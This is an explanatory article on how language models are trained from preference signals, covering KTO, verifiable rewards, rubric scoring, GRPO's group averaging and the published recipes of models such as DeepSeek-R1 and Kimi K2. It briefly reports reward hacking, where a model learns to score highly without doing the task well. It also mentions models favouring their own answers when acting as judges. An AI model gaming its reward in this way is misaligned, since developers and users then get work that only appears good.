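These experiments are weaker evidence for thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings than they seem, because the labels came from comparisons. The researchers took preference pairs and marked every winner good and every loser bad, which they call a naive assumption. In the example about US presidents, the answer that only apologises and suggests a web search would count as good. They also ran a test with only one answer per prompt, which removed 72% of the training data. The resulting model won 63.1% of comparisons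 with the dataset's own answers, against 60.0% for DPO, but the margins of error were nearly four points, so the difference could be due to chance. The experiments show that a training method doesn't need pairs, but not that clicks from real users are as informative as choices made by hired raters.

KTO's tolerance of labelling errors may help when the labels come from real clicks. When an answer labelled good has become much less likely than the reference point, v is close to zero and the answer hardly affects training. This protects the model from mislabelled answers, but can also make it ignore correct labels that are hard to learn from. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore expect DPO to work better on clean, consistent preference pairs. Researchers have extended KTO to other kinds of model, as in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025), but Lambert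 still lists KTO among the alternatives that developers have explored less than comparisons.

### Answers a program can check

For some tasks, a program can check the answer instead of a person. It can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run code on test cases. The reward is typically 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it is the simplest form of absolute feedback.

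The use of problems with checkable answers grew quickly. According to Lambert, Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, was trained on about a million preference pairs and then, in a short final stage, on about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, whose reinforcement learning relied mainly on such problems. An experimental version, R1-Zero, had only one other reward, for putting its reasoning and answer in the right format.

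*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts that DeepSeek avoided a learned reward model because its researchers found that such a model may be open to reward hacking in large-scale training. In reward hacking, the language model learns to get high scores without doing the task well. The researchers also gave up on scoring each step of the reasoning, partly because it was hard to define a step and to tell whether it was correct.

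A confident tone has no effect on a program that grades an answer by comparing two numbers. But the program checks only what it was written to check, so an answer that reaches the right number by faulty reasoning gets full marks. It also can't grade a letter of condolence, which has no correct number to compare against.

Checks can produce preferences too. Lambert describes pairing a correct solution with an incorrect one so that methods such as DPO can learn from the pair. For an instruction such as "start each sentence with the letter g", a developer can ask a model for one poem with the instruction and one without it, then label the first as preferred. The resulting data has the same format as other binary preference data, although nobody stated a preference.

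### Rubrics

Rubrics extend this approach to answers that a program can't check. A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt, and an AI judge decides whether the answer meets each of them. In Lambert's example, the prompt asks for five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit. The first criterion requires exactly five artifacts, the second requires each to come from a different culture and period, and later ones require engaging language and a thoughtful selection.

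A language model usually writes the rubric. Lambert reproduces one set of instructions for science questions that calls for 7 to 20 criteria. Essential, important and optional criteria get weights from 1 to 5, and common mistakes get −1 or −2. A simple way to combine these into a score is to add the weights of the criteria that apply and divide by the highest possible total.

Take a hypothetical question about a medicine, with these criteria:

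| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct maximum dose | 5 | Yes | No |
| Warns about other products with the same drug | 3 | No | Yes |
| Is concise | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Confuses milligrams with millilitres | −2 | No | No |
| **Score** | | 6/9 = 0.67 | 4/9 = 0.44 |

The completed rubric records what is wrong with each answer and how much each flaw matters. But because the score is a sum, B can make up for a missing dose by meeting less important criteria. The science instructions describe an essential criterion as one whose omission invalidates the answer, and a developer who applies this literally would have to give B a zero.

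Rubrics work best when they replace a vague judgement with several precise ones. For example, anyone can check whether a response includes five artifacts. But whether the selection is thoughtful is a matter of opinion, so the judge's weaknesses still affect that part of the score.

Developers have used rubrics for both absolute and relative feedback. *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a summary of how the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K2 model, describes pass-or-fail checks for mathematics, code and logic puzzles. For creative writing and other subjective tasks, the model compared its own answers in pairs, using rubrics to judge them.

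*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) goes further in replacing human preferences. For tasks that are hard to check, DeepSeek no longer trains a conventional reward model on human labels. Instead, the language model judges answers itself using rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its answers and its judging. DeepSeek reports better results with only a small, varied set of human annotations. Having one model do both jobs carries a risk because, as Lambert notes, language models tend to favour their own answers.

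### The group average

Even when the score is absolute, the training method often turns it into a relative one. DeepSeek introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) in 2024 and still used it to train the specialist models behind DeepSeek-V4. For each prompt, the language model writes a group of answers and each gets a score, R. The method then computes

A = (R − the group's average) / the group's standard deviation

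and makes answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely. The group's average does the job of the state value in the advantage function, so no second network has to learn it.

Suppose the model writes eight answers to a mathematics problem and two are correct. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one of the eight were correct, it would get +2.65. The same score of 1 for a correct answer therefore has a larger effect when correct answers are rare.

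Subtracting an average reward is an old way to make training less erratic. In the eBay project, Kreutzer and colleagues subtracted the average of all earlier rewards and found that this helped most when the rewards were noisy. GRPO subtracts the average reward for answers to the same prompt, so it also removes differences in difficulty between prompts.

Subtracting the group's average score also removes the absolute level. If a judge gives four answers rubric scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, the last one becomes more likely although it is poor. Scores of 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9 would have the same effect. A binary preference between two bad answers loses the same information. Pass-or-fail checks avoid part of the problem, because when every answer fails, none of them becomes more likely.

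Dividing by the standard deviation also removes information about how far apart the scores are. Suppose half of the answers to one prompt score 0 because they recommend a fatal dose, and the other half score 1. For another prompt, half of the answers score 0.52, and the other half score 0.50 because they have a misplaced comma. In both groups, the better answers get +1 and the worse ones get −1. If a developer leaves out the division, the first difference counts 50 times as much as the second.

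A model learns nothing from a group of answers that all get the same score, and this is a particular problem with pass-or-fail rewards. If a model solves a problem 90% of the time, 43% of groups of eight answers will be entirely correct. Rubrics give a wider range of scores, so ties are less common. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) tests this by training a small model with rubric scores and with a pass-or-fail reward, using eight answers per prompt. However, the researchers resampled tied groups only in the rubric runs, because they wanted to expose the problem with the pass-or-fail reward. Any advantage of the rubrics in this test therefore comes partly from the resampling.

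### Where human comparisons remain

The published recipes show comparisons losing their central place without disappearing:

| Model | Comparisons | Absolute signals |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 (2024) | About a million preference pairs | Checks on about 10,000 prompts |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | Reward models trained on preferences, for general tasks in the last stage | Checks on reasoning problems |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | The model compares its own answers to subjective prompts | Checks on mathematics, code and logic |
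| DeepSeek-V4 (2026) | No conventional reward model | Checks, and rubric-guided judgements for other tasks |

DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models and then, in the last stage of training DeepSeek-V4, taught a single model to match their predictions for each word fragment. This last stage used neither relative nor absolute rewards.

The table can't show what most leading companies do, because they publish few details. Lambert reports that the balance between human and AI preferences in the latest models is unknown, and that companies regard their human data as a major advantage over competitors. Some developers publish more. Nvidia combines human preferences with AI feedback to train its Nemotron models, and the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 were trained with DPO. Lambert says developers who collect preference data from people commonly train on the comparisons and keep any ratings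 as extra information.

Human comparisons are still used mainly for style, tone and other qualities that make a chatbot pleasant to use. These qualities have no correct answer to check against, and a rubric can list "engaging language" without defining it. Comparisons also suit image generators. Midjourney shows users several pictures for each prompt, and Lambert says that companies like it train their models on which one people pick. Users compare the pictures as a normal part of using the product, whereas a chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation to show a second answer.

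Cost, however, is a reason to use AI feedback. Lambert estimates that a single human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while an AI judgement costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human preferences are noisy but fairly unbiased, while AI preferences are consistent but biased. Some developers therefore send difficult cases to people and leave the rest to an AI judge. Lambert also says human data may give developers finer control over a model's personality, but no published study has tested this.
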